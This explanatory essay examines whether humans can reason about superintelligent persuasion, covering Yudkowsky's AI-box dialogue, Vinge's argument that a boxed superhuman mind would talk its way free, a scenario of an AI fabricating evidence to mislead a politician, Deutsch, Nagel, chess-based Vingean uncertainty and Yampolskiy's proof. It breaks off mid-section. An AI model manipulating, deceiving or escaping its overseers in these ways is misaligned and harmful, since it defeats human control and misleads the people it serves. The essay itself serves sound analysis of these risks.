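# Imagining Superintelligent Minds and Building Thought Experiments about Their Persuasive Power

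## What is being asked when we imagine a superintelligent persuader

A superintelligence is a mind, usually an artificial one, that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all kinds of thinking. People have argued for more than twenty years about what such a mind could talk a person into. The argument often stalls when one person says they cannot imagine anything a superintelligence could say that would persuade them, and another replies that this shows only the limits of their imagination.

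Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, published an early version of this thought experiment in 2002. Two people discuss keeping an AI on sealed hardware, where it can affect the world only through a communications channel to its programmers. One expects a "transhuman" AI (the older word for a mind above the human range) to talk its way out. The other sees no chance of that, since "I can always just say no", and cannot imagine anything even a transhuman could say to change this. The dialogue ends with an offer to bet on a role-play. Yudkowsky later made such bets with real people, and in *Shut up and do the impossible*, a later retelling, one of them uses almost the same words as the sceptic in the dialogue.

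That sceptic claims that no words would work and that none come to mind. Whether the second claim supports the first depends on what "imagine" means, and several other words in the dispute are just as ambiguous.

### Superintelligence, persuasion, thought experiment

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), defines a superintelligence as a general system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. A program that is superhuman at one thing, like the Go player AlphaGo, does not qualify. As a benchmark, the report suggests that the system should reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and finish perhaps ten times sooner. The report adds that the system would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, because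 limits from physics and the theory of computation would still apply.

Persuading people is a human activity, so anyone who stipulates a superintelligence in this sense, and then concludes that it would persuade better than the best humans, is mostly restating the definition. The word "virtually" does leave open that persuasion could be an exception. In *The Three AI Pills*, Mowshowitz (2026) treats that as about the most a sceptic can claim but rejects it, arguing that an AI would think much faster than a human persuader, know more, and notice every small reaction of its listener. None of this establishes how much better the AI would be, which is what people care about.

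Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) uses the word in nearly this way, for any influence directed at changing a person's belief or behaviour. It defines manipulation as persuasion that works by bypassing a person's capacity to reason, and treats deception as a special case of manipulation. It separates persuasion from coercion, which forcibly restricts someone's choices, and from nudging, which changes how the choices are laid out.

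Other researchers define persuasion differently. The review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) notes that some authors reserve the word for appeals to reason and evidence. The coding rules in *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of AI agents that influence one another, do almost the reverse, excluding plain factual argument and including tactics such as flattery, peer pressure and stressing that time is short. They classify a threat attached to the other side's decision as coercion. So if a superintelligence won someone over with only true and relevant facts, that would count as persuasion for Akbulut and colleagues but not under the rules of *Inter-Agent Influence*. There may be no clean way to settle this, since a persuader can also mislead by choosing which true facts to mention. Threats, bribes and drugs are a simpler problem. They change what people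 do by means other than ordinary communication, so anyone whose argument relies on them should say so.

A thought experiment is an imagined case in which someone stipulates certain assumptions and reasons about what would follow. The forum post *Could a superintelligence out argue a doomer* imagines a conversation between a superintelligence and a confident believer that AI will end in catastrophe. The author rules out bribes, blackmail and rearranging the brain with nanobots, then argues that if the superintelligence can rationally convince the believer, catastrophe is probably unlikely. This conclusion depends on the word "rationally". A superintelligence that lies, or shows only the evidence that favors its side, might convince the believer whether or not catastrophe is coming, and a ban on bribes doesn't prevent that. The author also needs to stipulate that the superintelligence doesn't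 deceive the believer before concluding that a believer who gave in was wrong.

### Four meanings of "imagine"

Someone who calls a superintelligence unimaginable could be denying any of four abilities:

- Knowing what it is like to be the mind. Nobody knows what hunting by echo is like for a bat.
- Predicting its exact words. A defendant cannot write out the prosecutor's closing speech the night before.
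- Understanding its words after seeing them. A student who could never have found a proof can still follow it line by line.
- Estimating what it could achieve. A family that hires the best lawyer in the city can expect a better result than it would get alone.

These come apart easily. A zoologist can estimate how many insects a bat will catch in an hour with no idea of what the bat experiences. The defendant who could not have written the speech will understand it perfectly well, and may have known for weeks that it would work. (AI researchers call one such combination Vingean uncertainty: not knowing which moves a smarter agent will make while still being able to predict that it will reach its goal.)

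A listener can understand a message without understanding why it works. People can follow every sentence of a good sales pitch and still be unable to say, a week later, why they bought the car. A superintelligent persuader would have to send messages that humans can take in, so we could read most of its words to us, but we might not understand why it chose them.

When we ask what a superintelligence could talk someone into, we are estimating what it could achieve. The sceptic in Yudkowsky's dialogue says they can't predict the words it would use, and draws a conclusion from this about what it could achieve.

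### Three conclusions from the same starting point

People who agree that a superintelligence is beyond imagining go on to infer quite different things. Some infer that it could do anything:

1. We cannot imagine the limits of what a superintelligence could do.
2. Where we cannot imagine a limit, there is no limit that matters. *(This step needs defence.)*
3. So a superintelligence could do anything, including talk anyone into anything.

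Few people state this argument so explicitly. The essay *The Power of Intelligence* describes the idea that a superintelligence's power is practically unbounded as something people often assume implicitly. The argument's middle step looks weak, because not knowing where a limit lies is no evidence that there is no limit. Those who expect great persuasive power usually have a better argument available, which doesn't depend on our being unable to imagine a superintelligence. Idle Words' *Superintelligence*, a sceptic's talk, presents the believers' case as one in which the machine uses "devious modeling" of our emotions and intellect to persuade us to give it factories or an internet connection. This version names a mechanism, but it still assumes that a good enough model of a person will find words that persuade that person. Even a perfect model could fail to do this, because there may be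 no such words.

Others infer that it could not do some particular thing:

1. I cannot imagine any words that would make me do this.
2. If there were such words, I would be able to imagine them. *(This step needs defence.)*
3. So there are no such words, and no superintelligence could find them.

The middle step is sometimes sound. A competent player who can find no way to lose at noughts and crosses from a given position is probably right that there is none, because there are few possibilities and the player has checked them. A two-hour conversation has far too many possibilities to check. Most adults have also been persuaded at some point by an argument that had never occurred to them, and just before hearing it, they could have truthfully said that they couldn't imagine what would change their mind.

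The sceptic may also argue "I can always just say no", which Mowshowitz mocks as "I would simply choose not to be persuaded". This defence appeals to willpower rather than imagination. Yudkowsky's other speaker replies that the AI would make you want to let it out. The power to refuse protects a person only as long as they want to refuse, and the persuader is trying to change what they want. This reply shows how the defence could fail, but not that a superintelligence could make it fail.

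A sceptic's case is stronger with a reason why certain beliefs will not shift. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a forum post from the worried side of the debate, predicts that powerful AIs could bring most people to do something "slightly crazy", such as turning against a longtime adviser on false evidence. But it concedes that they probably could not convince anyone that 1+1 = 3. A plausible reason for the difference is that people can check the sum for themselves but judge an adviser's loyalty largely from reports, which can be tampered with.

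Then there is the unimaginability objection proper, on which the whole discussion is empty:

1. We cannot imagine a superintelligent mind.
2. We can draw conclusions about what a mind could do only if we can imagine it. *(This step needs defence.)*
3. So we can conclude nothing about what a superintelligence could do.

This argument depends on an ambiguity in the word "imagine". If imagining a mind means knowing what it is like to be that mind, or predicting its words, the middle step is false, as the examples of the zoologist and the defendant show. If it means estimating what the mind could achieve, the middle step is trivially true, but the opening premise is then what the objector was supposed to prove.

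Genewein and colleagues describe two ways to understand superintelligence without imagining it from the inside. The first is to extrapolate from today's systems, though they admit that a superintelligence could turn out very different from the extrapolation. The second is to start from AIXI, a mathematically ideal agent that marks the theoretical limit of machine intelligence but that no computer could run.

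Their yardstick also gives a rough lower bound on persuasion, the least a superintelligence could achieve under the stated assumptions. If ten thousand barristers, psychologists and salespeople had ten years to prepare for one conversation with you, you could not predict their script, but you could form some opinion about your chances of resisting. If persuasion is among the tasks that a superintelligence does better than expert groups, your chances against it are no better. An upper bound is harder to set. AIXI bears on how well any agent could do in a given environment, and here the environment is a human listener, so we would have to know how easily people are persuaded before we could apply the mathematics to persuasion. The objection therefore keeps some force against precise claims, such as the probability that a given person will give way within two hours.

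### What "superpersuasion" covers

Superpersuasion is persuasive ability above that of the best humans. The term doesn't specify how far above or by what means, and people who argue about superpersuasion are often picturing different things.

To someone outside AI circles, "superhuman persuasion" tends to suggest ordinary conversation that magically always ends in agreement. Many who use the term professionally include blackmail, bribery and deception, and some add hypnosis and drugs. A person who finds the magic conversation absurd may readily believe that an AI could blackmail an engineer. In a discussion of the post *My brush with superhuman persuasion*, one person says flatly that current AI lacks superhuman persuasion, and a commenter responds by asking about AIs that put a person into a trance. The two could agree on every fact of that case and still disagree about whether to call it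 superhuman persuasion.

The story of the politician's adviser in *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* doesn't fit neatly into either of these readings. Over a month, a trusted AI makes its accusation, a think tank report that the AI fabricated supports it, constituents' emails (some real, some synthetic) add to the pressure, and the AI gives only weak counterarguments when the politician asks for the other side. All of this is communication, so it counts as persuasion, but none of it is brilliant speech. The AI's influence comes mostly from its position, and a fairly ordinary talker in the same position might achieve much the same result.

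Sources disagree just as widely about degree. Clark's 2026 newsletter *Import AI 462* puts "Superpersuasion" in the headline for experiments in which AI beat professional fundraisers by 5.9 points on a 100-point scale of agreement. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) reserved "superhuman" for the top of a four-step scale. From lowest to highest, the steps were: content about as persuasive as a low-quality article, typical human writing, the influence of a "country-wide change agent", and the power to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI later dropped persuasion from the dangers the framework addresses, a change that some critics singled out when Fortune (2025) covered the revision. The essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that a modest edge over humans, exercised through human allies, would be enough to take over a country, so the top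 step is unnecessary.

| Source | Means | Who is moved, and how far |
|---|---|---|
| Clark | Text conversation | Ordinary participants, by a few points more on average than human experts manage |
| *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* | Talk, emotional attachment, human proxies | Enough people to take power in a nation, as some humans have done |
| *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* | Trusted advice, selected or fabricated evidence, control over what the listener sees | Most people, to something slightly crazy |
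| OpenAI | Any content a model generates | Almost anyone, to act against their natural interest |
| Yudkowsky | Anything typed, lies included | Someone who has resolved in advance to refuse |

Evidence for one row of the table gives little support to the others. An average lead of 5.9 points could occur even if nobody ever abandoned a settled resolution, so it is weak evidence for the claims at the bottom of the table. People make the reverse mistake at least as often. Mowshowitz complains of sceptics who will count nothing as superpersuasion unless the AI can do it cold, at the first attempt, to everyone, with only text. Even if no AI could do that, the modest versions could still be true.

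Mowshowitz also relays an exchange in which Adrien Ecoffet asks whether a superpersuasive AI could get a high-speed railway built between San Francisco and Los Angeles for under $50 billion and within ten years, using existing construction technology. Dean W. Ball says no. Mowshowitz essentially says yes, but thinks the AI would have to take over at least the government of California in the process. It is hard to say who is right until someone specifies whom the AI may talk to, for how long, and what it may use besides words.

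## Vinge's unwritten story: imagining a greater mind from the inside

In 1962 Vernor Vinge, a high-school senior who later became a computer scientist and prize-winning science-fiction writer, planned a story about the first man whose mind was linked directly to a computer. In an introduction in *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge*, he recalls describing the plot to his younger sister, who found it dull except for the part about a chimpanzee. So he wrote about the chimpanzee and put off "the important story, the one with a human hero". John W. Campbell, the editor of the magazine *Analog*, bought the chimpanzee story, which appeared in 1966 as "Bookworm, Run!".

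Vinge never wrote the important story, the sequel. In a note to his 1987 collection *True Names and Other Dangers*, he says that he once tried something similar, and that Campbell turned it down in a letter that opened with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge had attempted a story like the sequel, although the anecdote often circulates as Campbell turning down a proposal for the sequel itself. Vinge describes the lesson he drew in a passage from the same book, excerpted alongside a notice by Leggiere. He had extrapolated technology in a straightforward way and found himself "precipitated over an abyss".

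Campbell's verdict is about writing. An author who presents a character from the inside has to supply the character's thoughts from their own. Vinge could write the chimpanzee, Norman Simmons, because nearly all Norman had gained was a superhuman memory. Norman can draw on every file the United States government owns, and Vinge shows this by having pages of manuals break into Norman's thoughts. When he passes a cargo vehicle, he gets its maintenance manual. When he needs a password in a hurry, he gets a mathematical report on passwords. He steals a light aircraft and stalls it, even with the flying instructions running through his head.

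### The wall across the future

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) extends the writer's difficulty to predicting the real future. Vinge expected technology to produce minds greater than ours, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called this the Singularity, a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". His main argument was an analogy with animals, which solve new problems hardly faster than natural selection does. Humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such experiments much faster still would leave us as far behind as we have left the animals. Vinge thought science-fiction writers were the first to notice the problem because they write specific stories about the future for a living, and they now met "an opaque wall".

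Vinge distinguished two ways a mind could be greater than ours. Weak superhumanity is a human-like mind running at high speed. Strong superhumanity is a different kind of mind, and he admitted it was hard to say precisely what that would be like. To show that speed alone isn't enough, he asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years of "doggy living", would arrive at any human insight.

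In the same essay, Vinge argued that nobody could safely keep a superhuman mind locked up, and he asked the reader to imagine being the prisoner. You are confined to your house, with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly than you do. Vinge had "little doubt" that, given some years by your own clock, you would think of advice that seemed useful to them and also happened to get you out.

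Ten years for the prisoner are about five minutes for the masters, who could read perhaps a thousand words in that time. The prisoner therefore has a decade to write one short letter, which is an enormous advantage in preparation but gives no extra time to wear the masters down. Whether that is enough depends on things Vinge left open, such as what the masters have resolved to ignore and whether they act on advice at all. But he clearly felt able to reason about what a superhuman mind would achieve by talking, because the prisoner is only weakly superhuman and a reader can imagine being in its place.

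In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson asked 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them. Several objected to his calling superhuman minds unknowable. Hanson's own objection, as Vinge restated it, was that a creature with a human level of cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way, though perhaps slowly. Vinge answered that he had no "killer argument" against this. His intuition still favored the strong claim, but he was ready to defend a weaker one, that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. In *Singularity*, a post to the mailing list where the discussion continued, Hanson (1998) said he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable".

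This is a much weaker claim. We can still predict a good deal about a mind that is "less understandable", just as we can predict that a stronger player will win without predicting the moves. Vinge even described a superhuman he found "fairly imaginable", a creature whose conscious part is no deeper than ours but whose intuition is extraordinarily good because a vast amount of work happens beneath its awareness. He also thought that speculation about such minds might be a matter of life and death, which suggests he believed it could lead to some conclusions.

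### What Nagel's bat shows

Thomas Nagel's 1974 paper "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" gives the best philosophical support for the idea that some minds are closed to us. By Nagel's definition, a creature has conscious experience if and only if there is something it is like to be that creature, *for* that creature. Most people accept that bats have experience, but bats find their way by sonar, which resembles no human sense. I can imagine having webbed arms, hanging upside down in an attic and catching insects in my mouth, but this tells me only what it would be like for *me* to behave as a bat behaves. Nagel wanted to know what it is like for the bat, and he had only human experience from which to imagine it.

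More science would not obviously help. In most subjects we make progress by moving away from how things appear to a particular observer, as when physicists describe lightning as an electrical discharge rather than by how it looks. But if the subject is how things appear to a particular creature, moving away from its point of view seems to lose what we wanted to understand. Nagel concluded that there are probably facts about experience that humans can never grasp. He thought we don't yet understand how the mind could be physical, but he did not conclude that it is non-physical.

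Nagel's argument implies that we may never know what a superintelligence's experiences are like, if it has any. It implies nothing about what the superintelligence will do, as the example of the zoologist who can estimate a bat's catch suggests. Nagel accepts that we know a good deal about how bats behave and how their sonar works. He denies only that we can learn from this what a bat's experience is like. He also allows that a robot might behave like a person while experiencing nothing.

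We often predict what other people will do by imagining ourselves in their position. As Nagel's bat illustrates, this works badly for minds unlike ours. A person who asks "what would I say if I were a superintelligence and wanted to get out?" learns what a human would say. But there are other ways to predict behavior, and physicians, animal trainers and insurers mostly rely on those.

The argument also applies in the other direction. If knowledge of behavior is separable from knowledge of experience, a machine could know a great deal about how people behave without knowing what fear or loyalty feels like, just as an angler can know how trout behave without knowing what it is like to be one. People sometimes find a machine's ignorance of those feelings reassuring, but it would not necessarily stop the machine from influencing them deeply.

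### Deutsch: one kind of understanding

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that strong superhumanity, as Vinge conceived it, does not exist. An adding machine can only do what it was designed to do, but a general-purpose computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. Past that threshold, better machines are only faster or have more memory. Deutsch holds that brains are physical systems that compute, and that humans have crossed a corresponding threshold in understanding, which makes them "universal explainers", able to create any explanation that any being could create. A greater mind could then exceed ours in speed and memory, both of which we can add to with computers, but it could not understand anything that we could never understand.

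This gives Deutsch a good answer to the fast dog. The dog never reaches human insight because it is below the threshold that we have already crossed, so it doesn't follow that a superintelligence will be to us as we are to dogs. Hanson made a broadly similar objection to Vinge.

The weakest point is the move from computing to understanding. With enough paper, a clerk could carry out every step of a strong chess program by hand and produce superb moves without understanding any of the plans behind them. John Searle made a similar argument famous in 1980, with a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules but understands no Chinese. If I could simulate a greater mind on paper, that would show that its thoughts can take place on my desk, but not that I can think them. Deutsch would say that people do more than follow rules, since they invent and criticize explanations, and that declaring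 some explanations off limits to us treats part of nature as a kind of magic. That seems too quick, since dogs' minds are limited and such a limit need not be magical. Deutsch's theory implies that humans have no such limit, which is a serious conjecture, but the theorem about computers doesn't prove it.

Time is also an obstacle, since something "understandable in principle" may take a person a million years to understand. A mind running at Vinge's million-fold speed does in one year what would take an unaided person a million. Defenders of Deutsch can fairly reply that nobody has to retrace a search to understand its result. Andrew Wiles spent about seven years finding his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and specialists could follow it in far less time. A good explanation takes less time to follow than the search that produced it, but some results may have no such explanation, and universality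 does not guarantee one for any particular result.

For persuasion, how long people take to understand an argument matters more than whether they can understand it in principle. A listener has to decide by the end of the conversation, or the end of the week. Following the argument is the easier half of the job, because the persuader has every reason to make it easy. The listener also has to notice what the persuader left out, and the persuader won't help with that. Deutsch's argument is about whether we could *eventually* understand what had happened to us, so accepting or rejecting it doesn't settle how persuasive a superintelligence would be. Even if he is right, one could still expect a superintelligence to persuade people very effectively, using only more preparation and a better memory than they have.

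### Golem, Greco and Kellhus

Campbell said that nobody could write the story, but several people have come close. Weak superhumanity, meaning a humanlike mind that runs faster, is within a novelist's reach. The novelist can spend a month on a reply that the character makes in a second, look up what the character is supposed to know already, and go back to plant a clue in chapter two. Portraying strong superhumanity, which goes beyond speed, requires some trick.

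"Golem XIV", by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, was published in full in 1981 and imitates a scholarly edition, with a foreword, two lectures and an afterword. Golem, a computer built by the American military to plan its strategy, loses interest in strategy, lectures to scientists about humanity and itself, and eventually falls silent. Lem writes out the lectures, a braver choice than most authors have made, and they are dense and clever. He protects himself by having Golem explain that it is talking down to its audience, so the reader credits Golem with the passages that seem brilliant and attributes the ones that seem ordinary to simplification. Lem never has to show Golem's full thoughts, because Golem simplifies them for its audience and then stops speaking.

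Ted Chiang's "Understand" (1991) is narrated by the greater mind itself. Leon Greco receives an experimental hormone after nearly drowning, and his intelligence grows until ordinary language is too clumsy for his thoughts. He designs a better language, which Chiang describes in ordinary English. At the climax, another enhanced man, Reynolds, destroys Greco by speaking a single word, "Understand". The word is harmless to readers, but it works on Greco because Reynolds has already arranged for him to carry the pieces of a fatal idea in his memory, which the word then assembles. Chiang can describe the preparation and the effect without having to find a real lethal word, which probably doesn't exist.

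R. Scott Bakker's fantasy trilogy *The Prince of Nothing* (2003–2006) has the fullest portrait of a superhuman persuader, and the blogger Scott Alexander has recommended it to people who struggle to imagine one. Anasûrimbor Kellhus comes from a monastic order that has spent two thousand years breeding and training its members for intellect and self-control. He reads small movements in people's faces, works out what caused their thoughts and feelings, and picks the reply that will lead them to think or act as he wants. He joins a holy war as a stranger and ends up as its prophet. Bakker often tells scenes from the point of view of the people Kellhus is manipulating, so readers see their awe and their feeling that he understands them, and infer his skill from the harm he does them. One of them, the barbarian Cnaiür, knows what Kellhus is and hates him for it, but still proves useful to him.

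Bakker's novels seem to offer little evidence about superpersuasion, even if they leave readers feeling that they know what it would be like. Bakker wrote the listeners as well as the speaker, so they give way to Kellhus because Bakker decided that they would, and he could as easily have had them refuse. He could also have written the same books in a world where nobody could ever persuade like that. An observation is evidence for a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false, and a gripping novel about Kellhus seems about equally likely either way. Similarly, Vinge's failure to write his story is evidence about authors, not about the powers of the mind he wanted to write about.

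Fiction helps make a claim specific enough to examine. Kellhus works face to face, over months, on people who are frightened, devout and far from home. Someone who says "I mean something like Kellhus" has specified a channel and a type of listener, so we can ask whether faces really reveal as much as Kellhus reads in them.

### The greater mind as narrator

Any author can write a greater mind from the inside if it is a human mind compared with a simpler one. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer uses this to get around Campbell's problem. He worries that a superintelligence would have options that humans could not have dreamed of, but he can't give an example, because any example he thought of would be one that a human had dreamed of. So he supposes that ants had somehow made humans serve the ants' wishes, and writes the humans' memoirs.

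In one of them, humans feel deep satisfaction whenever they kill an anteater that threatens an ant colony. They have covered much of the land with anteater farms so they can release an anteater beside a colony and spear it at the last moment. Sometimes they are too slow, which saddens them. The ants don't know this, and nobody could explain it to them, because they can't form the concept of a farm. In another, a council of humans tries to work out what ants would want if they could understand physics, and sends some ants off in a spaceship at nearly the speed of light.

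Conitzer asks readers not to take the details seriously, and he doesn't claim that the memoirs cover every possibility. They show that there can coherently be options nobody on the lower level could think of, since we have options that ants can't conceive of, but they can't show that a superintelligence would relate to us as we relate to ants. Conitzer considers the opposing view, that nothing important lies beyond what humans can learn, and says he is unsure how anyone could be confident of that. His evidence is that people still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum physics a century after its discovery. Deutsch would hardly accept this example, since he thinks the many-worlds interpretation explains quantum physics perfectly well.

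In the discussion, the programmer Hal Finney (1998) pointed out that a butterfly carries a rough model of its world, in which a person is a large moving thing to avoid. The model is often right at that level of detail, and Finney concluded that we might likewise predict simple things about minds whose inner life is far beyond us. The anteater farm shows how this can go wrong. An ant that expected humans to attack any anteater near the colony would be correct every time, but would still miss the most important fact about its situation. Our predictions about a greater mind could also be correct in the terms we use and still leave out what matters to us.

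The memoirs also bear on persuasion, although Conitzer wrote them for another purpose. In one, the humans may inform the ants but not act for them. They can tell the ants where food and predators are but cannot explain infectious disease, and the ants die of a fungus. Here a wider gap in intelligence makes it harder to persuade with reasons, because the listener can't understand them. In the next memoir, the humans may act in ways that ants can recognize, and they turn infected ants away from the colony, which works even though the ants don't understand disease. If the gap between a superintelligence and us were comparably wide, we should expect it to steer us more than explain things to us. But unlike Conitzer's humans, it could use its listeners' own language to tell them almost anything, including falsehoods.

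## The stronger chess player: predicting the result without the moves

A beginner playing chess against a grandmaster can be almost certain of losing without knowing what moves the grandmaster will make. Yudkowsky and others have used this example to answer people who say we can conclude nothing about a mind greater than our own.

Their usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online encyclopedia whose AI pages Yudkowsky largely wrote, argues that you can't predict exactly which move Deep Blue would make in every position. If you could, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making the moves you predicted, and you can't play that well. Its programmers couldn't predict its moves exactly either, but they knew it chose them to win, so they could predict the outcome of a game better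 than the individual moves.

This argument rules out only exact prediction in every position. A beginner can often see that the program is about to recapture a queen. The "you" in the argument also has to include any tools you use, because someone with a second copy of the program can foresee its moves but can also play as well as it does.

Arbital calls this Vingean uncertainty, after Vernor Vinge. As a program becomes more capable than we are, we grow less confident about exactly what it will do and more confident about the outcome. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, uses the idea to explain why it is hard to write a concrete story about how an AI with the wrong goals would do harm.

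Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely on the same distinction in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a passage quoted in *Book Review*, a discussion of the book, they say that what happens to everyone if somebody builds a superintelligence soon can be "an easy call", though they don't claim to know what the headlines about AI will be in two years. The book's online supplement, *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, uses the example of Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, whose victory is easy to predict even though its moves are not. The supplement then extends the claim well beyond chess to AIs that act in the real world, arguing that we can be more confident that a smarter AI will end up wherever it was heading.

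### How sure the beginner can be

Chess players can put a number on "hardly any doubt". The Elo system, named after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo, gives each player a rating based on past results. If the stronger player's rating is higher by D points, the formula for that player's expected score in one game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Equal players have an expected score of 0.5. With a gap of 200 points the stronger player expects about 0.76. With a gap of 800 points the exponent is −2, so E = 1/1.01, or about 0.99. We would expect the stronger player to take about 99 points from 100 games, and we can say this without predicting a single move.

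*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)*, a forum post, puts Stockfish's rating at 3700 and the human record, held by Magnus Carlsen, at 2882. In theory, Stockfish would score about 100 points for every point Carlsen scored, and the author expects that Carlsen's point would come from two draws rather than a win. This ratio is an extrapolation, because Elo ratings are only comparable among players in the same pool, and programs mostly play other programs. But even a rough rating is based on the results of many games rather than on a guess about how clever Stockfish must be.

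### An equally unpredictable opponent that loses

An opponent's unpredictability alone is no reason to expect to lose. A reader of Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Expected Creative Surprises* pointed out that an opponent that picks legal moves at random is also unpredictable, yet you can be fairly confident of beating it.

Arbital has a more precise version of this contrast. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you write down a probability for every legal move. Another player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random, using those probabilities. At each turn, your predictions for the two players' next moves are the same. Yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue, and you have a much better chance against RandomBlue.

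Suppose that in each position you give a total probability of 5% to moves that are terrible blunders, because you can't see what is wrong with them. That 5% reflects your own ignorance, but RandomBlue will actually blunder one time in twenty, so its chance of getting through forty moves without a blunder is 0.95^40, or about 13%. Deep Blue will hardly ever make such a move.

So your forecast of the result comes from knowing that Deep Blue selects moves because they lead to wins, not from forecasting the moves. With unlimited computing power you wouldn't need this knowledge, since you could work out every possible game from the rules of chess, but no human can do that.

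What you can learn from a surprising move also depends on knowing which opponent you are facing. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, the move is probably better than you realized, and you should expect to do worse than you thought. If RandomBlue makes the same move, it has probably drawn a bad one at random, and your chances have improved.

### The air conditioner and noughts and crosses

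The beginner also can't survey everything that the stronger player might do. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when we can't hold all of its possible strategies in our minds. Yudkowsky notes that this depends on the domain. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice on the board, but the novice can be quite sure about what it will do in the wider world, where it won't knock over the pieces. An agent can even be uncontainable without being smarter than we are if it searches among possibilities that people have trouble exploring, as in many stories about programs that find bizarre solutions.

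In the strong form of uncontainability, the agent knows facts that we don't and uses them in strategies that we wouldn't recognize as good even if we saw them in advance. Yudkowsky's example is someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. They would understand a plan to run cold river water over nearby surfaces, but they wouldn't recognize a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution unless someone ran the machine or explained it. An air conditioner compresses a gas, which heats it, releases that heat outdoors, and then lets the gas expand, which cools it. Someone who doesn't know how pressure affects temperature couldn't tell from the sketch that the machine would cool the house.

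The example shows that a solution can exist without our being able to recognize it, but not that a solution always exists. In the twelfth century the Indian mathematician Bhāskara described a wheel that was supposed to turn forever, and his readers were no better able to tell that it would fail than that an air conditioner would work. *Strong uncontainability*, a fuller account of the idea, gives arguments on both sides. We know chemistry well enough to be confident that no agent, however smart, can turn lead into gold by ordinary chemical reactions. But human psychology is complicated and poorly understood, and the tricks people have found for exploiting it were often surprising.

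If a superintelligence were strongly uncontainable in persuasion, you could read the whole transcript of a conversation with it beforehand, feel sure that it wouldn't persuade you, and be wrong. Similarly, people who read about a confidence trick often can't see how anyone fell for it.

Noughts and crosses is an exception because humans can already play it perfectly. Anyone who knows the basic strategy can force a draw, so a superintelligence that played by the rules could not beat them.

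*Rich domain* defines a domain as rich, relative to us, to the extent that it has too many irregular possibilities for us to search out all the best strategies, and that what we know of its workings doesn't let us easily rule out outcomes. Noughts and crosses lacks this richness. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* has a different requirement, that more computing power should lead to better results. A domain can meet the first requirement but not the second. For example, nobody could try every setting of a combination lock with a trillion settings, but if the lock gives no feedback on how close a guess is, a brilliant guesser has no real advantage over a dull one.

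*Advanced agent properties* states flatly that human psychology is a rich domain. This seems right for most conversations, because a persuader can judge its progress from the listener's frowns, questions and objections. The claim is much less clear for a listener who has decided to give the same answer whatever happens. Such a listener may be more like the lock.

### Yampolskiy's proof

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, offers a proof that people cannot "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions of a superintelligence, even if they know its final goals. It is a proof by contradiction:

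1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

This is the Deep Blue argument applied to decisions in general, and it needs assumptions that are easy to overlook in chess. Anyone who knows the right chess move can play it, but in other activities a person might predict what an expert will do without being able to do it, as when I predict that a surgeon will tie off an artery. The proof also ignores time. A clerk who carried out a chess program by hand would arrive at all its moves after enough centuries, but few people would call the clerk as smart as the program. Yampolskiy could fairly reply that a prediction centuries late is useless,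 but then the proof needs a time limit that it doesn't state.

The conclusion is also weaker than it may sound. If nobody can predict *all* of a superintelligence's decisions, then there are *some* that nobody can predict. The proof doesn't establish how many there are, or whether any would come up in a particular conversation. In noughts and crosses we could often predict a superintelligence's move, because only one move would avoid losing.

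Yampolskiy says explicitly that the result does not rule out statistical prediction that does better than chance. He also accepts that we can typically predict the overall behavior of an intelligent system without knowing the steps in between. He proposes measuring unpredictability by Bayesian surprise, the difference between an observer's beliefs before (the prior) and after (the posterior) seeing something. As a rule of thumb, he suggests that surprise increases in proportion to the difference in intelligence. The rule fails for noughts and crosses, where a genius who plays well is no more surprising than a careful child.

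*Stopped Watches and Data Analytics* (2017) describes a statistical model that assigns a probability to every possible chess move, based on how strong chess programs rate the moves and on a profile of the player's skill. When the player is human, those programs are stronger than the player, but we would have nothing stronger than a superintelligence to rate its choices. An observer could still collect cruder statistics, such as how often an AI flatters its listeners or asks for a small favor before a large one, without being able to predict its next sentence.

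### Whether a conversation is like chess

Forecasters of chess games have a known goal, fixed rules and a long record of wins to go on.

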